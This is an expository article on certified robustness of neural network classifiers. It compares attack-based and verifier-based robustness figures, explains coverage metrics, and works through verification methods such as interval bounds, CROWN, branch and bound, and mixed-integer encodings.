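# Certified robustness coverage and attack-found vulnerabilities in neural networks

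## Attacks, verifiers and the three possible verdicts on an input

A neural network is adversarially robust if its answers stay correct when somebody makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Networks trained only for accuracy usually lack this property. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too small for a person to see could alter an image classifier's prediction arbitrarily, and introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. Researchers now test for this weakness with attacks, which search for a change that makes the answer wrong, and formal verifiers, which try to prove that no such change exists. A published robustness figure may come from either method, and the two figures for the same network can differ widely. Most of the evidence on how they compare concerns image classifiers, and some concerns small control networks, such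 as those that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

### Margin and perturbation set

A classifier turns an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) into one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Write s(x, j) for the score of class j and y for the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others:

m(x) = s(x, y) − max { s(x, j) : j ≠ y }

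A positive margin means the network classifies the input correctly. If a network scores a photograph of a cat 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and lower for every other class, the margin is 1.5, and an attacker has to eliminate that margin to change the answer.

How much the attacker may change is a matter of definition. The usual perturbation set contains every version of the input in which no coordinate has moved by more than a radius ε:

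B(x, ε) = { z : |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also require z to be a valid input, with every pixel between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common radius is 8/255, or eight steps on the brightness scale of a digital image. Each photograph has 3,072 coordinates, so even counting only images in the usual 8-bit format, the set could contain up to 17 to the power 3,072 of them. That number has nearly 3,800 digits, which makes checking every image impossible.

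The network is locally robust at x if the smallest margin over the perturbation set is positive. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, treats robustness verification as the problem of finding this worst-case margin. An attack gives an upper bound on it, since every point the attack tries has a margin at least as large as the minimum, and a verifier gives a lower bound.

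### How PGD searches, and how it fails

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the common yardstick after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for it. PGD starts at a random point of the perturbation set and computes the gradient of the network's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel a fixed step α that way, pulls back any pixel that has left the set, and repeats:

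z ← clip( z + α · sign(∇L(z)) )

Strictly speaking, the procedure is an ascent, because the loss goes up. After dozens or hundreds of steps, the attack checks the answer and may restart from another point.

Any z in the set that the network misclassifies is a counterexample to robustness. If PGD finds none, one may still exist, because PGD has visited only a few hundred points of a vast set where the loss has many separate peaks. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found peaks of very similar height. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist.

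The search sometimes fails because of numerical rounding. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD on a published CIFAR-10 model that gave its predicted class a probability very close to 1. The gradient rounded to zero at almost every pixel, which left PGD with nothing to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient and lowered the measured robustness, even though it changed neither the network's answers nor its actual vulnerability. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that robustness is a claim about every point in the set, which a failed heuristic search cannot establish.

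### Defences that later attacks broke

This matters because attacks often miss adversarial examples that exist. For years researchers published defences on the strength of failed attacks, and other researchers then broke them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, from seven recent papers, and defeated all ten. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them appeared strong because of obfuscated gradients, meaning that some part of the defence, such as a random or non-differentiable step, left gradient attacks without a usable direction. The attackers worked around that part and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

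Researchers proposing defences responded by testing them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences, nearly all of which had withstood such tests, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate a failure rate for the field. Croce and Hein's results come closer to such an estimate. They ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but one case, a slightly more compute-intensive version of AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

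In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective, and used language-model agents to try to break them. In the published version, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences in the collection.

Some defences did hold. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the counterexamples that PGD found during training and reported 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same method and list 47%. But readers in 2018 had the same kind of figure for this defence as for the ones that collapsed. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, whereas a defender has to show that none exists. Running attacks cannot show that, which is why researchers build verifiers.

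### What a verifier returns

A verifier receives a network, an input, a perturbation set and usually a time limit. It returns one of three verdicts:

- certified: the margin is positive on the whole perturbation set;
- counterexample: here is a point z in the set that the network gets wrong;
- undecided: the program obtained neither result in the time allowed.

Much of the literature, including *FAME* (2026), writes UNSAT for the certificate and SAT for the counterexample. The labels can seem reversed because the program checks whether a counterexample exists.

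Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a certificate is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the field's annual competition, which reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A tool earns 10 points for a correct certificate or counterexample, gets none for an undecided instance, and loses 150 for a wrong result.

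A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input for which a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it reaches a verdict of robust or vulnerable on every input. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "undecided" is sound. Some authors define completeness more loosely, as certifying every robust input, which is also easy to achieve. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that an ordinary attack meets this looser definition if it answers "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample. It would then certify every robust input, along with an unknown number of vulnerable ones.

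Incomplete verifiers use an over-approximation that covers everything the network can do on the perturbation set and some things it cannot. From this they compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin, and the input is certified if the bound is positive. If the true worst-case margin is 0.3 but the computed bound is −0.2, the input is robust but the verifier cannot certify it, and running the same calculation for longer will not help. Li and colleagues therefore warn that "not verified" can mean either that the input is vulnerable or that the method is too loose.

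Complete verifiers avoid the looseness of incomplete ones but take longer. Most of the networks in this literature consist of ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Fixing which case applies at each unit makes the network a linear function, which is easy to analyze. But *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) notes that n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and proves that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Its test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLU units each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without checking each one, but sometimes too many remain to finish within the time limit, and the input stays undecided. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like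 an incomplete one, except that a longer limit will settle more inputs.

Ladner and colleagues describe a run of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with 1,000 seconds per image. All six networks came from certified training, which aims to make verification easy. The verifier still timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%. The timeout rate was 1.32% for one CIFAR-10 network and 14.33% for another. Some inconclusive verdicts have other causes. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), more than half of the inconclusive verdicts came near the 900-second limit, but almost a third came within the first seconds, because many tools reject instances they cannot handle.

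### Two bounds on true robust accuracy

What a user would like to know is the true robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly on their whole perturbation set. Two measurable shares enclose it. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. Attack accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after an attack. If the verifier is sound, every certified input is truly robust, so the certified inputs form a subset of the robust ones. On a truly robust input there is nothing for an attack to find, so the robust inputs form a subset of those that survive the attack. Counting each set and dividing by the number of test inputs gives

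certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

provided that all three refer to the same network, the same test inputs and the same radius.

The left-hand inequality requires the verifier to be sound for the network that people actually run. Szász and colleagues argue that current verifiers are not, because they assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1, so the order of additions, which differs between machines, can change a network's output. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

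The right-hand inequality requires only that each counterexample is genuine, meaning that it lies in the perturbation set and the network under test misclassifies it. A weak attack still gives a valid bound, though an uninformative one. Earlier editions of the competition allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input.

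Their CIFAR-10 results at radius 2/255 illustrate these bounds. The network with the most timeouts, a wide convolutional one, classifies 85.37% of the unaltered test images correctly. The verifier certified 60.28% of all images and left 14.33% undecided. The undecided images are all correctly classified, since an image the network already gets wrong is its own counterexample. The other correctly classified images, 10.76% of the test set, have a counterexample within the radius. True robust accuracy is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61%. For a narrower network at the same radius, the range is 66.04% to 72.62%. The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide one may well be more robust.

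Changing the verifier also changes the lower bound, even when the network stays the same. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) combined a fast verifier with a slower, tighter one on a classifier of handwritten digits. Certified accuracy rose from 22% to 36%, while the upper bound was 48%.

Comparing a verifier with an attack therefore means checking whether the verifier finds a counterexample for every vulnerable input that the attack finds, and how many of the remaining correctly classified inputs, those with no known counterexample, it certifies. Tjeng and colleagues achieved the ideal result for one MNIST handwritten-digit classifier at ε = 0.1. Their verifier found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and certified all the others, so the two bounds met at 95.62%.

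A verifier with a weak search may certify many images and still leave undecided one for which PGD finds a counterexample in a second. This loses information but doesn't compromise soundness, because the verifier never certified that image. If an image has both a certificate and a genuine counterexample, the verifier is unsound for that network.

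## How certified coverage is measured

Once a verifier has run on a test set, each input belongs to one of four groups. The network gets some inputs wrong before anyone alters them. Of those it gets right, some have a certificate, some have a known counterexample and some are undecided. Let W, C, F and U be the sizes of these groups (wrong, certified, falsified, undecided) and N the size of the test set:

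N = W + C + F + U

The usual measures of coverage are fractions built from these counts. They differ mainly in the denominator, which can change the measured coverage from 28% to 92% for the same network and verifier.

### The measures and their formulas

All four counts can be calculated for the α,β-CROWN runs that Ladner and colleagues describe. CNN-7, the narrower of their two CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255, correctly classifies 83.54% of the 10,000 unaltered test images. The verifier certified 66.04% of the images and timed out on 6.58%. So W = 1,646, C = 6,604 and U = 658, which leaves F = 1,092. For the wider network, W = 1,463, C = 6,028, F = 1,076 and U = 1,433.

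| Measure | Formula | CNN-7 | Wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | (C + F + U) / N | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Certified accuracy | C / N | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Attack accuracy | (C + U) / N | 72.62% | 74.61% |
| Undecided share | U / N | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Attack success rate | F / (C + F + U) | 13.07% | 12.60% |
| Share of instances solved | (C + F) / (C + F + U) | 92.12% | 83.21% |
| Certified share of correctly classified inputs | C / (C + F + U) | 79.05% | 70.61% |
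| Certified share of survivors | C / (C + U) | 90.94% | 80.79% |

The attack accuracy here uses every counterexample from the verifier's run. PGD alone might have found fewer, which would have made the attack accuracy higher.

The attack success rate has two definitions. The table divides by the number of correctly classified inputs. The other definition divides by all inputs and counts images the network already misclassifies as successes, which gives (W + F) / N, or 27.38% for CNN-7. Maleki and Adibi subtract the success rate from 1 to get an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which works only with the second definition. For CNN-7, 1 − 0.2738 gives the correct bound of 72.62%. Subtracting the first rate gives 86.93%, which is higher than the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

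### What the denominator does

The three measures of certified coverage differ most for CNN-7 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. At radius 1/255, the network classifies 4,121 of 10,000 images correctly. Of these, the verifier certified 2,781 and timed out on 236. The certified images are 27.8% of all images, 67.5% of the correctly classified ones and 92.2% of the survivors, meaning those that were certified or timed out.

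Dividing the number of correctly classified and certified inputs by all inputs gives certified accuracy, which measures how often the network is both right and provably stable. Both ordinary mistakes and fragility lower it. Dividing by only the correctly classified inputs removes ordinary accuracy from the comparison, but the resulting share can rise when the network makes more mistakes. Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 images right and a verifier certifies 600 of those 900, or 67%. If retraining makes the network misclassify 200 of the uncertified images it used to get right, and nothing else changes, the certified share rises to 86% while certified accuracy stays at 60%.

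The certified share of survivors mostly measures how much the verifier could prove, but it also depends on the attack. A better attack raises the share even if the verifier certifies no more images, because images with counterexamples no longer count as undecided. For CNN-7, the share is 91%, but it would have been 79% if nobody had found the 1,092 counterexamples.

The share of instances solved counts proofs and counterexamples equally, as the competition's scoring does, so it can be very high even for a network with almost no certified inputs. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta et al., 2025) ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for one network at radius 0.03. The verifier found counterexamples for 925 images, certified 13 and timed out on 62, so it solved 93.8% of the instances but certified only 1.3%.

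The share of instances solved can also rank a less robust network above a more robust one. On MNIST at radius 0.03, the verifier solved all but 4 of 993 instances for a two-layer network, with 294 certificates and 695 counterexamples. For a six-layer network, it left 125 of 840 instances undecided and returned 402 certificates and 313 counterexamples. The share solved is 99.6% for the first network and 85.1% for the second, although the second is clearly more robust.

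### One name for several quantities

Papers do not use these names consistently. Maleki and Adibi call the verified lower bound "empirical robust accuracy", then shorten it to "robust accuracy". But Li and colleagues use "empirical" for attacks and for defences without guarantees, so readers used to that meaning could easily mistake this lower bound for an upper bound. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses "robust accuracy" for the true share, computed over correctly classified inputs only, and notes that other authors include misclassified inputs.

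"Verified" is also ambiguous. Afzal and colleagues use it only for certificates. In the competition report, it also covers counterexamples, which account for 1,182 of the 3,164 instances listed as verified by α,β-CROWN.

The certified property can also differ. This report defines robustness as giving the correct answer on the whole perturbation set. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires only that the network's answer does not change, as does Afzal and colleagues' standard definition.

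Under the looser definition, an image the network misclassifies still counts as robust if the wrong answer never changes. The certified count may then include part of W, so C / N is no longer a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a more lenient property. Some handwritten digits look like both a 1 and a 7, so the researchers let nine other classifiers vote and accepted any label that at least three of them chose. For the six-layer MNIST network at radius 0.03, this raised the number of certificates from 402 to 431 without changing the network, verifier or radius.

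### Two networks whose order is unknown

Of the two CIFAR-10 networks, CNN-7 has higher certified accuracy at radius 2/255, but the wide network's attack accuracy is two points higher. Their intervals for true robust accuracy overlap, so it is unknown which network is more robust.

The order depends on how many of the undecided images are in fact robust. If that share is p for both networks, the wide network is the more robust one when

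6,028 + 1,433p > 6,604 + 658p

which holds when p is above about 0.74. The counts give no way to estimate p. The certified shares of survivors, about 91% and 81%, do not help either, since they only describe how much work the verifier left unfinished.

At radius 8/255 the uncertainty is much smaller. The verifier timed out on 1.34% of the images for CNN-7 and 1.32% for the wide version, and it certified about 96% of the survivors for both. The intervals are 35.49% to 36.83% for CNN-7 and 34.60% to 35.92% for the wide version. They overlap slightly, but the wide network would be more robust only if it had at least 90 more robust images among its 132 undecided ones than CNN-7 has among its 134. The networks tested at 2/255 and 8/255 are different, each trained for its own radius, so the comparison does not show that larger radii are easier to verify.

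These intervals are wide because of unfinished computation, not sampling error. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a certified accuracy of 66% is about half a percentage point. Testing more images would not reduce the other 6.58 points.

### Measuring without a fixed radius

Certified coverage measured at a single radius can hide differences between networks. Maleki and Adibi combined two verifiers on two MNIST networks and certified 88% of inputs for each at radius 0.1. At 0.25, they certified 36% for one network and 78% for the other, though some of that difference may be due to the verifiers.

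An alternative is to find the critical radius of each input, ε*(x), which is the largest radius at which the network still classifies every altered version correctly. The critical radii of many inputs form a robustness distribution. Among correctly classified inputs, it gives the robust share at every radius at once:

robust share at ε = share of inputs with ε*(x) ≥ ε

Bosman and colleagues estimated these distributions for 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. From the first 100 training and first 100 test images, they kept those that each network classified correctly, which left 2,301 network-image pairs. For each pair they searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, allowing the verifier up to an hour per query.

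A certificate at one radius covers every smaller radius, and a counterexample at one radius is valid at every larger one, so each answer rules out part of the grid. The search method, called k-binary search, runs k queries at once and cancels any that another answer has made unnecessary. If the verifier certifies an image at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, the recorded value is 0.003. With k = 2, searches on the training images averaged about 12 queries. The whole experiment at that setting used 8,132 hours of processor time, or about three and a half hours per pair.

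Which network was most robust depended on the radius. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. The second network was very fragile on some images, but its median critical radius was the highest of the twelve networks.

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions for training and test images. They also report that 11 of the 12 distributions are consistent with a log-normal shape, which would let researchers estimate robustness at many radii from a modest sample. The evidence for that shape is limited, because a statistical test failed to reject it on samples of about 100 images but did not support it on samples of 400. They attribute this to the test being too strict on large, discretised samples. But a larger sample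 also makes real departures easier to detect, so the log-normal curve is best treated as an approximation.

An image that is fragile for one network is not always fragile for another. Across pairs of networks, the average rank correlation between critical radii was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between image classes for most of the MNIST classifiers they studied, so a network can be much weaker on one class than its overall figure suggests.

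Time limits do not disappear when the radius varies. They show up as a verification gap, the distance between the largest radius with a certificate and the smallest with a counterexample. For the 12 simple networks, time-outs and other failures widened this gap in only 61 of the 2,301 cases. Larger networks and networks trained against attacks were much harder:

- For one convolutional MNIST network trained against attacks, failures widened the gap on every test image, and the average gap was 0.036.
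- For a convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, the average gap was 0.046, which is wider than the common test radius of 8/255, or about 0.031.
- For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier settled no query at any radius for 30% of test images after ordinary training and 62% after PGD training.

Bosman and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 networks out of their further analysis for this reason. So far, robustness distributions are precise mainly for small MNIST networks. An average certified radius, common with statistical certificates, is more compact, but it doesn't show the crossings between networks that appear in the full distribution.

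### Time limits, verifiers and selected inputs

Giving a sound verifier more time can only add certificates and counterexamples, so a coverage figure is specific to its time limit. Limits vary widely. The competition caps each set of test problems at about six hours, so anyone proposing a set with more problems has to allow less time for each. The competition allows 100 seconds per image for vision transformers and 20 seconds per problem for sentence classifiers. *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies robustness to changes in a few pixels, allows 1,800 seconds for most networks, whereas earlier work allowed five hours.

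Queries can run out of memory as well as time. Bosman and colleagues compared search settings by running 107,495 queries, of which 3,432 timed out and 6,205 ran out of memory. A time limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hardware.

The choice of verifier can matter even more. Maleki and Adibi tested a fast verifier based on linear programming and a slow one based on semidefinite programming, which gives tighter bounds. At radius 0.1, the fast verifier certified 42% of inputs for one MNIST network and 82% for another. The slow verifier certified 88% for both but took about five and a half hours per input. PGD succeeded on 10% of inputs for the first network and 12% for the second, so true robust accuracy is between 88% and 90% for the first and exactly 88% for the second. The networks therefore differ by at most two points in robust accuracy, and the 40-point difference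 came almost entirely from the fast verifier's looser bounds.

The choice of inputs can change a coverage figure just as much. For the competition's vision transformers, the test set's organizers removed every image on which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, as well as the images that a simple verifier could certify easily. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the easily certified images but kept some with counterexamples, which make up about 18% of the CIFAR-100 set.

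Excluding images before calculating a verifier's success rate could change the rate considerably. Suppose a quick method certifies 6,000 of the 6,604 certifiable images for CNN-7, and an evaluation excludes those along with every image that has a counterexample. The verifier's rate on the remaining 604 certifiable and 658 undecided images is 48%. On the full test set, the same results give a certified accuracy of 66% and a certified share of survivors of 91%.

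Another competition set samples images by how long α,β-CROWN ran on them. For each of the six networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, it contains two images that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. Time-outs make up 30% of this sample but 5% of the full runs. Such sets are useful for comparing verifiers on hard problems, but a rate measured on them is a poor measure of how robust the networks are.

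Pooling results can also make a coverage figure hard to interpret. *FocusBranch* reports 2,799 of 3,189 "candidate instances" verified, or 87.8%, but this total combines several networks and budgets of three to six changed pixels, so it is not the certified accuracy of any one network at any one budget. The rate was 99.8% at three pixels and 86.6% at five, and two of the harder networks were included only at three pixels.

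### What a report needs to state

A reader can interpret a coverage figure, and convert it into the other measures, if the report gives:

- **The four counts.** Percentages are enough only if their denominators are clear.
- **The property.** This includes the perturbation set, the radius, and whether the network must give the correct answer or merely keep its original one.
- **The verifier and its resources.** The time limit, hardware and memory all affect how many inputs stay undecided.
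- **The attack.** The number of steps and restarts matters, as does whether the verifier's own counterexamples are included.
- **The choice of inputs.** The report should describe any filtering and give the sample size. With 100 randomly chosen images, the standard error of a share can be as large as five percentage points.
- **The number of trained networks.** Certified robustness can differ greatly between networks trained from different random seeds, the subject of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, so a result for one trained network may not hold for the training method in general.

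## How a verifier finds counterexamples and proofs, and what each costs

How many inputs a verifier leaves undecided depends on how tightly it can bound the margin and how long it takes to improve a loose bound. A network with one input and two ReLU units is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the original input is x = 0, the perturbation set runs from −1 to 1, and the margin is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

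One of the two ReLU terms is always zero and the other equals |x|, so the margin is 1.5 − |x|. Its minimum is 0.5, at x = 1 and x = −1, so the network is robust. Nobody can simplify a network with thousands of units this way, so a verifier has to work from the individual units. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) explains several methods on a similar toy network with two inputs.

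### Interval bounds

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit, one layer at a time. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, using a matrix of weights W and a vector of constants b, and then applies ReLU to each sum. Suppose the previous outputs lie between l and u. Write μ = (l + u)/2 for the midpoints and r = (u − l)/2 for the half-widths. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the new midpoints and half-widths as

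μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. The sums then lie between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends gives the bounds for the next layer. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the worked network, both ReLU inputs range from −1 to 1, so both outputs range from 0 to 1. The lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the method fails to certify this input, even though it is robust. The bound allows both outputs to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. Intervals give the range of each unit but not how the units vary together, and the resulting errors build up from layer to layer.

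Some of this looseness is easy to avoid. Suppose the correct class scores h + 2 and its rival h + 1, where h is a hidden value between 0 and 3. The margin is always 1, but subtracting the rival's highest score from the correct class's lowest gives a lower bound of 2 − 4 = −2. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction into the last layer and bound the margin directly. The bounds can still be very weak for networks whose training did not take them into account.

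### Linear bounds on an unstable ReLU

CROWN, a method introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps track of how the units depend on the input. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit always passes z on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always returns zero. Such a unit is stable, and a verifier can treat it as exactly linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

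αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

The method then works backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
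2. Replace each ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative. The sum can only go down.
3. Substitute the formula for the previous layer, and repeat until only the network's input remains.
4. Minimize the resulting linear function, a·z + c, over the perturbation set. For an original input x and radius ε, the minimum is a·x + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

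In the worked network, both ReLUs have negative weights, so CROWN uses the upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. The terms in x cancel, so the lines add up to 1 for every x. Interval bounds miss this cancellation because they don't track how the two ReLUs are related through x. CROWN's lower bound is therefore 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which proves robustness without splitting.

CROWN needs l and u for every unit before it can draw the lines, so it repeats the backward calculation for each layer. For a network with m layers of n units, the amount of computation grows at most in proportion to m²n³. Zhang and colleagues report that a network with over 10,000 units takes about a minute on one processor core. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's average certified radius was 26% larger than that of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope. CROWN took about 17 seconds per image,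 compared with 9 for Fast-Lin.

The choice of α matters when an unstable unit has a positive weight. Consider a second margin, in which two identical hidden units cancel:

m(x) = 0.2 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x)

The true margin is 0.2 everywhere, but the verifier treats the units separately. With the upper line for the first and a lower line for the second, the bound is

0.2 − (x + 1)/2 + αx = −0.3 + (α − 0.5)x

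With a slope of 0 or 1, the lowest value is −0.8, no better than interval bounds give. With a slope of 0.5, it is −0.3. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) search for good slopes by gradient ascent on the bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the bound is looser but still sound if the search stops early.

Another option is to give the problem to a linear-programming solver, which minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. For each unstable unit with output y, the constraints are that y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y lies on or below the upper line, which together form a triangle. If l and u are fixed for all units, the best slopes give the same bound as the solver. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than the solver when it also tunes the slopes used to compute l and u, because a narrower range shrinks the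 triangle. For the cancelling units, however, the triangles cannot give a better bound than −0.3, so a proof requires another method.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides the problem until the bounds are tight enough. The interval bound of −0.5 on the original margin was too loose to prove robustness, but splitting the input range at x = 0 tightens it. For x between 0 and 1, the first ReLU's output is at most 1 and the second's is 0, so the margin is at least 0.5. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry, and the two halves cover the whole perturbation set, so the network is robust. The same split also works for the margin with the cancelling units. Both units are linear on each half, so they cancel under linear bound propagation, which gives the true value of 0.2.

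The general algorithm, as Bunel and colleagues describe it, keeps a list of unsettled subproblems and computes a lower bound on the margin for each one. If the bound is positive, the subproblem cannot contain a counterexample, so the algorithm discards it. Otherwise, the algorithm tries to find a point in the subproblem with a low margin. If that margin is negative, the point is a counterexample and the search ends. If not, the algorithm splits the subproblem and continues. If the list becomes empty, the input is certified. If time runs out first, the lowest bound among the remaining subproblems is still a valid lower bound on the margin, though too low to certify the input.

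A verifier can split either the input region or the sign of a ReLU's input z. Splitting the region is simple and works well for small control networks, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. It scales badly to images, because halving the range of every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image once would produce 2³⁰⁷² regions. Splitting on a ReLU creates one subproblem with z ≥ 0 and another with z < 0, and the unit is linear in each. Bunel and colleagues developed a quick estimate of how much each possible split would raise the bound, which helps the verifier choose a useful one.

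Ordinary bound propagation uses only part of the information in these splits. It can treat the chosen ReLU as linear, but it still minimizes over the whole perturbation set, including inputs that the split has excluded. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) corrects this by adding one number β ≥ 0 per split. Suppose propagation gives the lower bound 0.2 + x for x between −1 and 1, in a subproblem that requires x ≥ 0. Ignoring the requirement gives a minimum of −0.8. Subtracting βx never raises the function where x ≥ 0, so the minimum of 0.2 + x − βx over the whole interval is also a valid lower bound for the subproblem. With β = 1, that minimum is 0.2. β-CROWN tunes β and the slopes together by gradient ascent, and any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound.

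The extra term also helps the verifier detect impossible combinations of signs. In the worked network, x and −x cannot both be negative, but a verifier that splits on both ReLUs still creates that subproblem. Xu and colleagues point out that branch and bound may not be complete without a way to detect such cases, because it could fix every sign and still have a negative bound for a subproblem that contains no inputs. They check for this with a linear-programming solver, but only when necessary. With β-CROWN, the bound for an impossible subproblem can rise without limit, so the verifier can detect it without the solver.

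Bounds that are quick to compute let a verifier examine far more subproblems. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 problems for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. For one network, a branch-and-bound verifier based on linear programming averaged 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the problems. β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and timed out on 3%. It explored about 208,000 branches per problem, compared with about 1,000 for the older verifier. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since β-CROWN runs on graphics processors and the older verifier does not. But this is also an advantage of the method, because linear-programming solvers are hard to run efficiently on graphics processors.

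The splits form a tree, and a proof needs a positive bound at the end of every path. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied these trees for α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above. They list average tree sizes of 163 to 2,535 nodes, depending on the network. The bound never fell along 97% to 99% of the paths for four of their five networks, and along 72% for the fifth. The bound can fall because the verifier retunes the slopes after each split and may end up with worse ones. Because the bound mostly rises, Ren and colleagues let their verifier split several ReLUs at once and then search for the point where the bound first becomes positive. This reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems.

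### The mixed-integer encoding

A complete verifier can also pass the exact problem to a general optimization solver. Tjeng and colleagues encode each unstable unit with an extra variable a that can only be 0 or 1. For a unit y = max(x, 0) whose input x lies between l and u, the constraints are:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)
- a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal x, and the first then requires x ≥ 0. If a = 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second requires x ≤ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. The rest of the network is linear, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which mature commercial solvers exist.

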